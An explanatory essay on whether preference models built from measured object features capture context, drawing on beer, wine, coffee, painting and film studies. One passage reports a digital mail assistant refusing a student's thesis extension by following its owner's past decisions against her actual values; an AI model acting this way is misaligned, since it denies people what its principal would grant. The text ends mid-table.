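# Whether preferences learned from observable features capture context-dependent judgment

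## What does it mean to learn preferences from observable features?

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that tries to infer what people like or would choose from their past ratings and choices. Most methods describe each object by a list of measured properties and look for a rule that relates those properties to the ratings. Streaming services use such rules to recommend songs, food companies use them to adjust recipes, and AI companies use them to train chatbots to give answers that people approve of. But the list of properties usually leaves out much of what influences a judgment, such as what a person has already heard about the object, where she grew up, and who is watching her choose.

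In *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning*, Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues (2024) measured 226 chemical properties of each of 250 Belgian beers and trained models to predict how much people liked them. The inputs to such a predictor describe the liquid in great detail, but they don't include the beer's name, its price, or anything about the drinker, who may be a student at a party or a collector who waited a year to open the bottle.

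### Features, context and two kinds of model

A feature is a measured property given to a model as input. A beer's alcohol content is an object feature because it belongs to the beer and stays the same no matter who drinks it or where. Context is everything outside the object that changes the judgment, such as the label, the price, the occasion, the company, the drinker's culture and the other beers on the menu. Context that is recorded and given to the model also becomes a feature, but not an object feature. The two kinds of feature are easily mixed. In *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences*, Oren, Sela and colleagues (2020) listed the price of snack foods with their calories, although a shop can change a snack's price without changing the snack.

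A model that has only object features takes the form

liking = f(object)

where f is whatever rule the model has fitted. The fuller form is

liking = f(object, context, person)

If a program fits the short form by minimizing squared error, then with enough data it learns the average liking of each object across the people and settings that supplied the ratings. The short form therefore depends on that particular mix of contexts, which usually nobody has recorded.

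The rule f can be complicated even before context is considered. Oren and colleagues computed the same visual features for fractal images, faces and snacks, and found that a higher hue value (towards the blue end of the scale) went with higher ratings for fractals and lower ratings for snacks. The result held in the laboratory, online and in a preregistered replication. A single set of weights for all kinds of object would therefore get the effect of hue wrong for fractals, snacks or both.

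Economists have valued goods by their characteristics for decades. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1976, reprinted from a 1966 article), Lancaster assumed that goods supply characteristics in fixed proportions and that people have preferences over those characteristics, not the goods themselves. A basket of goods x yields characteristics z = Bx, where the table B lists how much of each characteristic one unit of each good supplies, and the consumer ranks baskets by a utility function u(z). B is the same for everyone, but u may differ between buyers to reflect their individual preferences.

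Context is harder to represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks, whose preference depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Economists have tried to account for this with "household production functions", which describe what a household gets out of the goods it buys, but these functions are very difficult to determine.

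### Liking, preference and value

Liking is a reported degree of enjoyment or approval, usually a rating. A preference is a ranking of options, which a person may state or show in choices. A value is something a person considers good or important on reflection. A driver may enjoy the strong ale on a menu most but order the alcohol-free beer because she thinks it is wrong to endanger others. Someone who saw only her orders would conclude that she likes alcohol-free beer.

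Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, separates several things that people mean by "prefer". One is an enjoyment comparison, as when he says that his dog prefers ground beef to dry food. Another is a total comparative evaluation, a judgment that one option is better than another once the person has weighed every consideration she thinks relevant. A third is a choice ranking, which is what she picks when she knows the options. He argues that economists should mean total comparative evaluations, a position he defended against later critics in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024). If he is right, preferences in the economists' sense already reflect context, because circumstances such as having to drive are among the things she weighs.

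Ratings and choices can also differ in the laboratory. In experiments by Oren and colleagues, people tended not to choose the sharper of two face images, although sharpness had no effect on how they rated faces. Snack prices affected choices even after the analysis controlled for each person's ratings, but their effect on the ratings was unstable. A model trained on people's snack ratings would therefore learn somewhat different preferences from one trained on the same people's choices among the same snacks.

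Values are harder to infer from observable features than preferences are. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital assistant that handles an academic's mail. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency, and the assistant refuses because the academic has turned down such requests before, for the sake of consistency. She would have said yes, because in a case this severe she puts care for the student above the rule. The assistant had her past decisions but not the values behind them. Hegemann and colleagues define values as guiding principles that hold across situations and differ in importance, and that become observable only when expressed in particular contexts. This makes values hard to learn from a record that leaves out the contexts. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025)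 distinguishes values from shallow preferences using an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A value is a second-order desire, something a person wants to want, whereas a shallow preference is something she simply wants.

AI research often ignores the distinction between values and preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values and that 82% let preferences stand in for them. Two readers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, so the percentages are approximate, but the majorities are large. Developers usually train a chatbot by collecting human comparisons of its answers and fitting a reward model to them, which then scores new answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out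 that this method treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference.

### Missing inputs, or something else?

A model that uses only observable features does not fully capture what people like, choose or value. Research on this gap repeatedly examines three kinds of context: expectations, culture and other people. An expectation effect is a change in liking caused by what a person believes about an object before or while experiencing it. Culture shapes which features people learn to enjoy and what those features mean to them. Social influence leads people to like or choose what others have liked or chosen, and social signalling leads them to choose or praise something partly because of what doing so tells others about them.

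The central question is whether the gap comes only from missing inputs. If it does, adding columns to the table for the price, the drinker's country, and the number of friends present would help close it, and f(object) would become f(object, context, person). Collecting the data may be expensive, but it is possible in principle.

Alternatively, part of the gap may remain no matter what inputs are added. One reason to suspect this is that people often have no ready-made preference to record. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people form preferences in new contexts through reflection, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction constructs preferences as well as revealing them. Still, someone with enough inputs might be able to predict how a preference will form. Values raise a different difficulty, because a model with every conceivable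 input might predict exactly how the academic will answer a student when she is tired on a Friday afternoon, yet contain no information about whether she would stand by the answer on Monday.

### How to score a predictor

Before anyone can argue about the gap, someone has to measure it. The commonest measure is R², the share of the variation in ratings that a model accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(rating − prediction)² / Σ(rating − average rating)²

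The numerator is the sum of the model's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from always guessing the average. A perfect model scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and a model with a larger total squared error than that scores below 0.

Unlike R², rank correlation measures only how well two lists agree in order. It runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. Suppose people rate five beers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model predicts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The rank correlation is 1 because the order is right, but every prediction is two points too high. The squared errors add up to 20, compared with 10 for always predicting the average rating, so R² is −1. A barman could use this model to choose which beer to stock, but a brewer could not use it to find out whether anybody will enjoy the beer. An ordinary correlation,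 which measures how closely two lists follow a straight line, needs squaring before anyone compares it with R². If a feature has a correlation of 0.5 with ratings, the best straight-line rule from that feature accounts for only 0.25 of their variation.

Neither score means much on the data that a model learned from, since a flexible enough model can memorise them. Researchers therefore hold some objects back as test data. In the beer study, one linear model had an R² of 1 on its training beers but about −11 on the test beers. However, a held-out test guards against little besides memorising. If the training and test ratings come from the same website, the reviewers saw the labels in both, and a model can do well on the test by relying on patterns that would not hold in a blind tasting or another country.

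The main such reason is proxies, which are features that predict liking only because they go together with the real cause. Ashkinaze and colleagues imagine a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and who all happen to be family doctors. An assistant that has learned "family doctor" fits every past choice as well as one that has learned "explains things", and the two make different recommendations only when the patient needs a specialist.

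They then based an experiment on this pattern, showing language models 5, 20 or 40 invented user choices in which a value, such as avoiding harm, always came with the same surface trait, such as formal language. Then they swapped the pairing and asked which option the user would take. On average, the nine models picked the option with the value 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Telling the models to go by the deeper value helped a little, but the rate stayed below half. The value and the trait explained the original choices equally well, so the models had not misread the evidence when they tended to favour the trait. More choices of the same kind could not have shown them which explanation was right.

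### Predicting an average and predicting a person

The score also depends on whether the model must predict one person's liking or the average across many people. The average is much easier to predict because averaging cancels out much of the variation between individuals.

Researchers can separate shared taste, private taste and noise by having the same people rate the same objects twice. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces in two sessions a week apart. Shared taste is the variation in ratings that raters agree on, private taste is the variation that a rater repeats but others don't share, and noise is the variation that doesn't repeat. Raters also differ in their average ratings, but the reason for these differences is often unclear. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking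 voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) give the example of someone who rates three recordings 1, 2 and 3 when the group's averages are 3, 4 and 5. She may enjoy the recordings less, or she may give high ratings less readily. Analysts often set personal averages aside for this reason.

Suppose they have done so, and the variance of a single rating (its average squared distance from the mean) is 100 units: 30 from shared taste, 30 from private taste and 40 from noise. The best possible model of the form f(object) predicts the shared part exactly but none of the rest, because private taste and noise differ between people drinking the same beer. Its R² on single ratings is therefore 30/100, or 0.30.

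If the target is instead the mean of n raters, the shared part stays at 30, since it is the same for all of them. The other 70 units partly cancel, because one person's odd enthusiasm offsets another's odd dislike, and the variance of a mean of n independent deviations is one nth of the variance of a single one. So

R² = 30 / (30 + 70/n)

| Raters in each mean | Shared taste | Private taste | Noise | Best possible R² |
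|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 30 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.998 |

The model is the same in every row. The group sizes are realistic, since the beer study had a panel of 16 trained tasters and an average of 922 online reviews per beer. The model that scores 0.998 on a large group's average would still score 0.30 on the next customer, so the higher score does not show that it explains nearly everything about taste in beer. Even if that customer rated the same beers until the noise averaged out, the ceiling would rise only to 30/(30 + 30), or 0.50. The rest of the customer's stable taste is private, and no rule that treats all drinkers alike can predict it.

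In real ratings, a group's averages can be reliable even when its members' tastes differ widely. Among the women whom Leder and colleagues asked to rate by their own taste, shared taste accounted for 15.9% of the variance for paintings, private taste for 46.5% and noise for 22.6%. Most of the rest came from differences in the women's average ratings. For faces, shared taste accounted for much more, at 44.7% against 25.7% for private taste. The correlation between two women's ratings of the paintings was only about 0.2, yet Cronbach's alpha, a common index of how reliable a group's mean ratings are, was 0.92. Bruder and colleagues found the same pattern among 62 listeners who rated recorded voices. Between 59% and 75% of their stable taste was private, depending on the style of singing or speech, while alpha was between 0.90 and 0.95. Someone who saw only the alphas would wrongly conclude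 that the people in each group had much the same taste.

Context can affect any of the three shares, so they don't correspond to the object's part, the person's part and chance. If every drinker sees a beer's price, it pushes all their ratings of that beer the same way, and the effect counts as shared taste although nothing in the liquid produced it. When reviewers copy one another, their deviations no longer cancel out, so these also count as shared taste. A liking that someone brought from her home country counts as private if the other raters grew up elsewhere, and as shared if they all grew up there too. The effect of her mood on one particular evening counts as noise. A model that reaches the full 0.30 on single ratings may have learned what people enjoy in beer, or it may partly have learned which chemical profiles are common in expensive beers.

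## How well does chemistry predict which beers and wines people like?

Schreurs and colleagues found that the chemistry of 250 Belgian beers predicted their average scores from online reviewers fairly well, but their average scores from blind tasters hardly at all. Either the blind scores were too noisy to predict, or the model of the online scores had learned something besides taste, or both.

### Two sets of scores for the same beers

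The beers came from 22 styles, including lagers, strong ales, sour fruit beers and beers with little or no alcohol. The 226 chemical measurements for each beer included alcohol, sugar and protein content, bitter acids from hops, and more than 200 flavour compounds.

One set of scores came from a panel of 16 people, whom the researchers picked from 30 volunteers for their sensitive and consistent palates. The panellists agreed on a vocabulary, then tasted the beers blind, from black glasses, at a controlled temperature. They scored 50 attributes, such as bitterness and banana aroma, and also how much they liked each beer overall. The other set came from about 180,000 reviews on RateBeer, a website for beer enthusiasts. The reviewers could see the label and drank at whatever temperature and in whatever surroundings they chose. The researchers rescaled each person's scores to make generous and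 strict judges comparable, then averaged the scores for each beer.

They trained ten types of model on 175 of the beers and tested them on the other 75, with each style split between the two groups. Three were linear, five combined decision trees, and the other two were a support vector machine and a neural network. Gradient boosting, one of the tree methods, did best overall. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which sorts the beers with yes-or-no questions such as whether the alcohol content is above 6%. The program fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

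Gradient boosting predicted appreciation in the online reviews with an R² of 0.67, but the panel's appreciation with an R² of 0.09. The two sets of appreciation scores had a rank correlation of only 0.29, although the panel and the reviewers largely agreed about how bitter, sweet and alcoholic the beers were. Price had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the reviewers' scores and 0.19 with the panel's.

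### Could noise explain the gap?

Schreurs and colleagues suggest that their models predicted the reviews better partly because averaging hundreds of reviews removes more noise than averaging 16 people's scores. Readers can use the published figures to check how much of the difference this explains.

Suppose the panel and the reviewers had exactly the same shared taste, and the review averages measured it without error. The correlation of 0.29 would then mean that shared taste accounted for 0.29², or about 8%, of the variation in the panel's averages. The rest would be noise, along with private tastes that 16 people are too few to average out. If both sets of scores have the same spread, and rank correlations behave roughly like ordinary ones, this assumption also implies values for four other results:

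| Result | Expected if noise were the whole difference | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between price and panel scores | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| R² for the panel's appreciation | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| R² for a model of both sets of scores together | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| The same, with a label for the source of each score | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The expected price correlation is 0.49 × 0.29, and the expected R² for the panel is 0.67 × 0.29². The last two rows concern models that Schreurs and colleagues trained on the pooled data, where each beer had one chemical profile but two different scores, one from the panel and one from the reviewers. Without a label for the source, a model had to make the same prediction for both. If the panel's scores were mostly noise, the best prediction for the panel would be 0.29 times the prediction for the reviewers. The best single prediction would be halfway between the two,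 at 0.645 times the reviewers' prediction, which gives an R² of 0.67 × 0.645². With a label for the source, the model can predict the two sets of scores separately, so the expected R² rises to the mean of 0.67 and 0.06.

The reported values are all close to the expected ones, and with so few test beers the remaining differences mean little. Noise alone would have weakened the blind panel's correlation with price about as much as was observed. The price correlations are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that price affects the reviewers but not the panel, as Schreurs and colleagues suggest, although experiments with false price labels do show that price can change liking.

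However, the assumption implies that the panellists agreed with one another very little. If shared taste explains only 8% of the variation in scores averaged over 16 people, it must explain about 0.6% of the variation in their individual scores. Two recent studies suggest that people agree more than this, even about products that are much more alike.

*AI-driven prediction of consumer liking of coffee from sensory data* (Gunning, Serantes Laforgue and colleagues, 2026) analysed ratings from 118 Californians who tasted a single coffee brewed in 27 ways. Dividing a model's mean squared error by 1 − R² gives the variance of the ratings it was predicting. By this method, the variance was about 3.0 for single ratings and about 0.07 for the averages of the 27 brews. Once the noise that remains in an average of 118 people's ratings is subtracted, shared taste accounts for between 1% and 2% of the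 variation in single ratings. This is low, but at least twice the share required for noise to explain the beer results.

In *TasteBench*, Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues (2026) examined more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based foods. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.077, or very roughly 8% shared variation. The tasters were judging how closely each food resembled the animal product it imitated, which may be easier to agree on than liking.

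The 250 beers, in 22 styles, differ from one another far more than the 27 brews of one coffee, so the beer panel probably agreed at least as much as the coffee drinkers did. Noise probably explains much, but not all, of the gap between 0.67 and 0.09. To check the panel's consistency, the researchers served 12 samples again in other sessions and found no significant difference in 95% of comparisons. This doesn't settle how noisy the scores were, because noise also makes real differences hard to detect.

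The panel and the reviewers may also have been judging different things. The panel tasted between 5 and 12 beers of the same style in each session, so a panellist may have judged a lager against the other lagers. If so, the panel's scores would have lost much of the difference between styles, which is easy to predict from chemistry. Each session included two reference beers to help keep the scale constant, but these may not have removed the effect entirely. The online reviewers gave lagers and non-alcoholic beers low scores as a class. They also knew each beer's name and reputation, and could read what others had written about it.

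### How a chemical model can learn about reputation

A model given only chemical measurements can still learn about a beer's reputation, because the chemistry indicates the beer's style. High levels of lactic acid indicate a sour beer, and the bitter acids from hops indicate a hoppy one. When Schreurs and colleagues added each beer's style as an input, R² for the online reviews went from 0.67 to 0.66. They think the model could already infer the style from the chemistry, although some styles also had too few beers for the label to be much use. If they are right about the chemistry, a model without style labels can still use whatever is associated with a style, including its usual price and its reputation among enthusiasts.

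The test doesn't show how much of the 0.67 depends on reputation. Sour beers scored well on the website, possibly because reviewers enjoyed the acid, because they admired the small breweries that make such beers, or both. Chemical data can't be used to separate these explanations if nearly all the beers with a lot of lactic acid come from those breweries.

A small example shows the size of error that this can cause. Suppose that

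liking = 1 × taste + 2 × prestige

and that prestige rises by 0.5 for each extra unit of taste, because good beers tend to become famous. A model sees the taste of each beer but not its prestige:

| Beer | Taste | Prestige (hidden) | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 12 |

The rule "liking = 2 × taste" fits these beers perfectly. One unit of the slope comes from taste and the other from the prestige that accompanies it (2 × 0.5 = 1). If the brewer of B improves its taste from 4 to 5 but its reputation stays the same, the model predicts that liking will rise from 8 to 10. It rises only to 9, because taste alone adds 1 per unit.

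Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In general,

learned slope = true slope + (effect of the hidden variable × its rise per unit of the visible one)

The second term can be large enough to reverse the sign. If better taste, as the model measures it, lowered liking by 0.5 per unit, the model would learn −0.5 + 1 = +0.5 and recommend a change that made people like the beer less. Testing more beers from the same shops wouldn't reveal the error. To find it, someone has to change the taste while keeping the prestige the same.

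The same problem arises among the chemicals. The most important predictor in the review model was ethyl acetate, a fruity compound that yeast produces during fermentation. Its concentration correlates with that of alcohol (0.72) and with that of esters as a whole (0.77), the family it belongs to. Schreurs and colleagues warn that gradient boosting tends to pick one variable from a group of correlated variables and neglect the others, so the top-ranked compound may not be the one that people enjoy.

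### Changing the beer and asking blind tasters

Schreurs and colleagues changed a beer's taste without changing its prestige. They added a mixture of compounds that the model ranked highly, including ethyl acetate, lactic acid and alcohol, and several related compounds to a blond ale. The paper gives the target concentration as the 95th percentile for blond ales in one place and as the average for the style in another, so the exact dose is unclear. Members of the trained panel compared the altered and unaltered beers side by side in dark glasses, with 13 or 20 judgments per test. Significantly more of them preferred the altered beer. They also preferred the altered beer in a second test, when the mixture had no added alcohol, and a similar mixture improved an alcohol-free beer.

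The tasters couldn't see a label, so reputation can't explain their preference, and the model must have learned more than which beers were famous. The low R² for the blind panel is also less discouraging, because recommendations based on a model of online reviews worked on blind tasters.

The experiment can't show how much of the model's accuracy comes from taste, because a choice between two glasses shows which one people prefer but not by how much. In the example above, blind tasters would prefer the improved version of B whether the true slope was 1 or 2. The researchers also added the compounds together, to avoid an unbalanced flavour, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. They compared the altered beers only with unaltered ones, so adding fruity flavours to a bland beer without using a model might have worked just as well.

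Alcohol was the second most important predictor by one measure, yet the blond ale improved without any added alcohol. Schreurs and colleagues had already suspected that the very low scores of non-alcoholic beers on the website inflated alcohol's importance. Those scores could reflect the flavours that brewers lose when they remove the alcohol, or what enthusiasts think of alcohol-free beer.

A newer experiment also measured the size of the change. For *Volatile and Nonvolatile Contributors to Lager Beer Acceptability in High-Flavor-Liking Consumers*, Borcherding, Booth and colleagues (2026) had 134 people in Ohio taste 18 lagers from coded cups. The tasters fell into two groups, one preferring stronger flavours and the other milder ones. Borcherding and colleagues used the beers' chemistry to model the average liking of the 66 people who preferred stronger flavours. The model fit very closely,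 with a cross-validated score of at least 0.93 on a scale like that of R². But they had measured thousands of chemical signals in only 18 beers, which makes it easy to find some that follow the ratings by chance, so the tasting that came afterwards is better evidence.

They invited the same group back for that tasting, and 32 people came. The researchers took the least popular lager and added 11 compounds that the model associated with liking, at the levels found in the most popular lager. About 67% of the tasters preferred the altered version, but its average rating was only 5.7 out of 9, against 5.5 for the original. The researchers then took the most popular lager and added four compounds associated with disliking. This time 77% preferred the original, and the average rating fell from 6.6 to 5.3.

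The 11 "good" compounds closed very little of the 2.4-point gap between the most and least popular lagers in the first tasting. The least popular lager averaged 4.3 in that tasting and 5.5 in the second, before anyone added the flavourings. That rise, which came with fewer tasters and different beers for comparison, was larger than the change the 11 compounds produced. Part of the rise may be chance, since the lowest of 18 scores tends to go up when measured again.

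Tasters couldn't detect the mixture of four "bad" compounds in water, but in beer it made the drink more bitter and harsh. Because the mixture's effect depended on the rest of the liquid, we can't simply sort ingredients into likes and dislikes. A model can represent this dependence only if it allows for interactions between features.

### Predictions beyond the beers in the data

Many flavours improve a drink in small amounts and spoil it in large ones. When Schreurs and colleagues plotted their model's predictions against the concentration of each important compound, they found that predicted appreciation stayed constant above a certain concentration. This is wrong, because some compounds that the model associated with liking smell bad at high concentrations. Ethyl acetate smells of nail polish, and methanethiol smells of rotten cabbage.

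The error has two causes. The model had no examples of the harm, because all 250 beers were on sale and brewers seldom sell a beer that smells of nail polish. The line is flat because decision trees divide the beers at thresholds within the range of the training data, so every concentration above the highest threshold gets the same prediction. A linear model with a positive slope would fail differently, by predicting that enjoyment keeps rising with concentration.

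The 75 test beers couldn't reveal the problem either, because they were commercial beers too. The R² of 0.67 measures how well the model predicts people's liking for beers similar to those it was trained on. A brewer using the model to search for the best recipe would soon reach beers unlike those, and nothing in the predictions would keep the search away from an undrinkable one.

One remedy is to make some bad examples on purpose. Gunning and colleagues studied 27 coffees from an experiment that combined three brewing temperatures, three strengths and three levels of extraction. Tasters rated each cup's acidity as too high, too low or about right, and they disliked cups with too little acidity nearly as much as cups with too much. A model trained on such data can learn that acidity has a best level, at least within the range of those brews.

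### Blind grades for wine

Models have predicted blind scores for wine better than they predicted the panel's scores in the beer study. *Modeling wine preferences by data mining from physicochemical properties* (Cortez, Cerdeira and colleagues, 2009) used 6,497 samples of vinho verde, a light wine from northwest Portugal. At least three assessors from the official certification body tasted each wine blind and graded it from 0 to 10. The model predicted the median grade from 11 routine laboratory measurements, such as alcohol, acidity, sugar and sulphates.

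The best model, a support vector machine, gave the exact grade for 62% of the red wines and 65% of the whites. If a prediction also counts as correct when the true grade is one of the two grades nearest to it, the figures rise to 89% and 87%. These figures are less impressive than they sound because most of the wines had middling grades. Calling every red wine a 5 would be right about 43% of the time, and answering "5 or 6" every time would be right for about 82% of the reds and 75% of the whites. The model had very few examples of the lowest and highest grades in the data, 3 and 9, and never predicted either.

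More recent methods have not improved much on these results. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) reports mean squared errors on the red wines of 0.43 for a linear model, 0.41 for gradient boosting and 0.44 for a neural network. Since the grades have a variance of about 0.65, each model accounts for roughly a third of the variation. This is well above the 0.09 for the beer panel, so at least some blind scores are partly predictable. But the wine models had many more examples, and the assessors were certifying a single type of wine, so they probably had more of a common standard than people rating how much they enjoy a beer.

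The public data can't be used to test whether the wines' reputations would have improved the predictions. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Wine Quality* page lists laboratory measurements, the grade and the colour, but no brand or price.

### Do better chemistry or more personal inputs help?

Thomas and colleagues tested whether better chemical models lead to better predictions about food. They took three models that classify single molecules as sweet, bitter, sour or umami with 84% to 90% accuracy, and used each to help predict which of two plant-based foods tasters would find closer to the animal product. The predictions were about 68% accurate with each model, compared with 50% for guessing. A description of separate molecules leaves out the food's texture and how its ingredients combine, which also affect taste.

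On the pairs that the tasters had compared, the best model agreed with the panel's average 66% of the time, and the median taster agreed with that average 65% of the time. Noise in the averages limits the agreement any model could reach to about 83%. Models in 2026 can therefore predict a group's preferences about as well as one typical taster can, with considerable room for improvement.

The coffee study had both chemical measurements and answers from the tasters. A model with only chemical measurements and brewing settings reached an R² of 0.24 for the averages of the 27 brews. For single ratings, none of these inputs correlated significantly with liking. This isn't surprising, because a chemical model can predict at most the taste that people share, which made up no more than about 2% of the variation between single ratings.

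A model with three of each taster's own answers reached 0.47 on single ratings: whether the coffee had the right strength of flavour, whether it had the right acidity, and whether it tasted sweet. None of these is a feature of the coffee itself, because two people can drink the same coffee and disagree on all three. Calling the acidity "just about right" also partly expresses liking for the coffee, so some of the 0.47 comes from using one measure of liking to predict another. Even sweetness has no simple chemical equivalent here. Black coffee contains too little sugar to taste, and Gunning and colleagues think the tasters may have been responding to caramel or fruit aromas, or to the absence of bitterness.

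Few datasets include even this much about the drinker. Schreurs and colleagues suggest that demographic information about the tasters could help future models account for age and culture. *Artificial Intelligence and the Generative Science of Food Formulation* (2026), a review of the field, says that current datasets rarely capture context, earlier experience and expectations in detail.

### What wine buyers pay for

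Prices are another record from which people try to infer preferences, and in the case of Bordeaux they depend mostly on the label. Combris, Lecocq and Visser (1997), in *Estimation for a Hedonic Price Equation for Bordeaux Wine*, applied Lancaster's idea that goods are bundles of characteristics. They estimated an equation of the form

price = a + b × label characteristics + c × sensory characteristics + error

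where b and c stand for the price difference that goes with each characteristic when the others stay the same. The label characteristics are facts that a buyer can read on the bottle, such as the vintage. The sensory ones came from juries who tasted the wines and graded them.

The label characteristics essentially determined the market price, and the sensory ones added little. The juries' grades depended mainly on the sensory characteristics. This makes sense because a shopper usually has to pay for a bottle before tasting it, whereas a jury member tastes the wine before grading it. The shopper may also want something the jury isn't asked about, such as a bottle that will impress a guest.

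A program that used chemistry and prices to learn what wine drinkers enjoy would have the same problem as the model that had data on taste but not prestige. It would link certain chemical profiles to high prices, and if famous vineyards tend to make wines with those profiles, it could predict the prices of other Bordeaux wines quite well. But it would also predict a high price for a little-known grower's copy of a famous wine, when buyers might pay less because they don't recognize the name.

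## How well do the features of a picture predict who will find it beautiful?

Pictures are a good test of how well a predictor can do with object features alone, because researchers can show people a painting without giving its title, painter or price, and can give a computer the same image. Buyers of Bordeaux, by contrast, pay mostly for what they can read on the label.

### From a painting to a predicted rating

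Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020; journal version 2021), in *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration*, tried to predict how much people would like 1,001 paintings in a broad range of styles. Seven people rated every painting in a laboratory, and 1,359 people rated about 60 each online, all on a four-point scale.

The model is a weighted sum:

liking = w₀ + w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

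A positive weight means that people tend to like paintings with more of that feature. The researchers built the model in four steps:

1. A program computed low-level features from the pixels, such as blur and the contrast in hue and brightness. It also divided each painting into regions and recorded properties such as the size and position of the largest one.
2. Thirteen people with experience of art rated four high-level features: whether each painting was abstract or concrete, dynamic or still, hot or cold, and positive or negative in emotional tone. The model used their average ratings. Emotional tone is different from liking, since many people admire Munch's *The Scream*.
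3. Lasso regression, a method that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero, cut the list to nine low-level and four high-level features.
4. Linear regression found the weights that best fitted one set of ratings, and the researchers used those weights to predict other ratings.

The high-level features are less objective than the low-level ones. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020) had 100 students rate three abstract artworks on 14 scales. The students agreed about whether a work was warm or cold, heavy or light, and happy or sad, but not on the other 11 scales, which included "lively–still" and "negative–positive". An average of 13 opinions about how dynamic a painting is may therefore poorly describe how dynamic it looks to a particular viewer. However, Iigaya and colleagues could predict fairly well from the low-level features alone whether a painting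 would score high or low on each high-level one.

The weights predicted every laboratory participant's ratings better than chance, whether the researchers had fitted them to that person's ratings of other paintings, to the other six participants' ratings, or to the online ratings. Weights from the laboratory also predicted the online raters' ratings. This is the cleanest test, because the others predicted laboratory ratings, which had already helped to select the features. In the paper's graphs, the average correlations between predicted and actual ratings for online raters are below 0.6, so the model accounted for less than about 36% of the variation in a typical online rater's ratings.

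In the beer study, the chemistry may have predicted ratings partly because it revealed each beer's style. Iigaya and colleagues checked for the same problem by removing the effect of genre preferences, and their model could still predict which paintings people would prefer within a genre. They also asked 382 other people to rate 716 photographs. With low-level features alone, the average correlations between predicted and actual ratings were below 0.4, which corresponds to less than 16% of the variation. But weights fitted to the photographs also predicted liking for the paintings, and vice versa.

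When the researchers fitted separate weights to each online rater, they found three groups. About 78% of people favoured concrete images, such as scenery and impressionist paintings, 15% preferred abstract art, and 7% preferred dynamic images, such as cubist ones. These percentages are rough because the researchers estimated 13 weights per person from only about 60 ratings. Replacing one shared set of weights with a set for each person changes the model from f(object) to f(object, person), even though all its inputs still describe the painting.

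In *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (2023), Iigaya, Yi and colleagues repeated the test with six people, who each rated 1,000 paintings in a brain scanner over four days. The weighted sum again predicted everyone's ratings. They also retrained a neural network, originally trained to recognise objects in photographs, to rate paintings. It was about as accurate as the weighted sum, although the researchers had not specified which features it should use. The choice of those 13 features was therefore probably not what limited the weighted sum's accuracy, although the network might have improved with more training.

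The brain scans suggested that people do something similar to the model when they look at an unfamiliar painting. Early visual areas mostly tracked low-level features, later areas tracked more of the high-level ones, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose with liking. However, Iigaya and colleagues acknowledge that how much someone values a thing also depends on her motivational state and the context. Their model can't represent this because it keeps each person's weights fixed.

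John O'Doherty, the senior author, told Medical Xpress (2021) that the method had not explained the preferences unique to an individual. He suggested that these might depend on what a painting means, the viewer's past experiences and other personal traits. He said a model might still learn them, but only from a more detailed study of each person, and the results might not apply to anyone else.

Some evidence suggests that meaning matters. *Prediction of beauty and liking ratings for abstract and representational paintings* reports a regression with an adjusted R² of 0.80 for liking of representational paintings. Its inputs included people's ratings of how meaningful and emotional the paintings were. But that R² measures how well the regression fitted its own data, and people may call a painting meaningful partly because they like it.

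In *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, a commentary on the 2021 paper, Zhang and Kreiman suggest that researchers could extend the approach to judgments about ethics, trust and politics. Leaving out meaning would be a more serious problem for those judgments. A photograph of one man pushing another looks much the same whether he is attacking the other man or saving him from a car.

### Predicting beauty from moment to moment

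*Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* (Ekinci, Buhlmann and Kaiser, 2026) tested similar features on films. In one experiment, 37 people watched the nature documentary *Home*. In another, 30 watched *Loving Vincent*, a film about Vincent van Gogh animated in the style of his paintings. The films played without sound, and viewers moved a slider to show how much the images appealed to them at each moment.

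A program computed 12 features from each frame, covering colour, symmetry, motion and what the researchers call visual fluency, which is roughly how easily the parts of an image combine into a whole. The researchers fitted weights to some segments of a film and predicted the ratings of another segment. They also fitted weights to the average ratings of all viewers but one and predicted that viewer's ratings. In a third test, they used weights from one film to predict ratings of the other.

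All of these predictions beat chance, but some beat it much more consistently than others. The table gives Cohen's d, which here is the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings divided by the standard deviation of that correlation across viewers.

| Source of the weights | *Home* | *Loving Vincent* |
|---|---|---|
| The same viewer's ratings | 2.03 | 1.58 |
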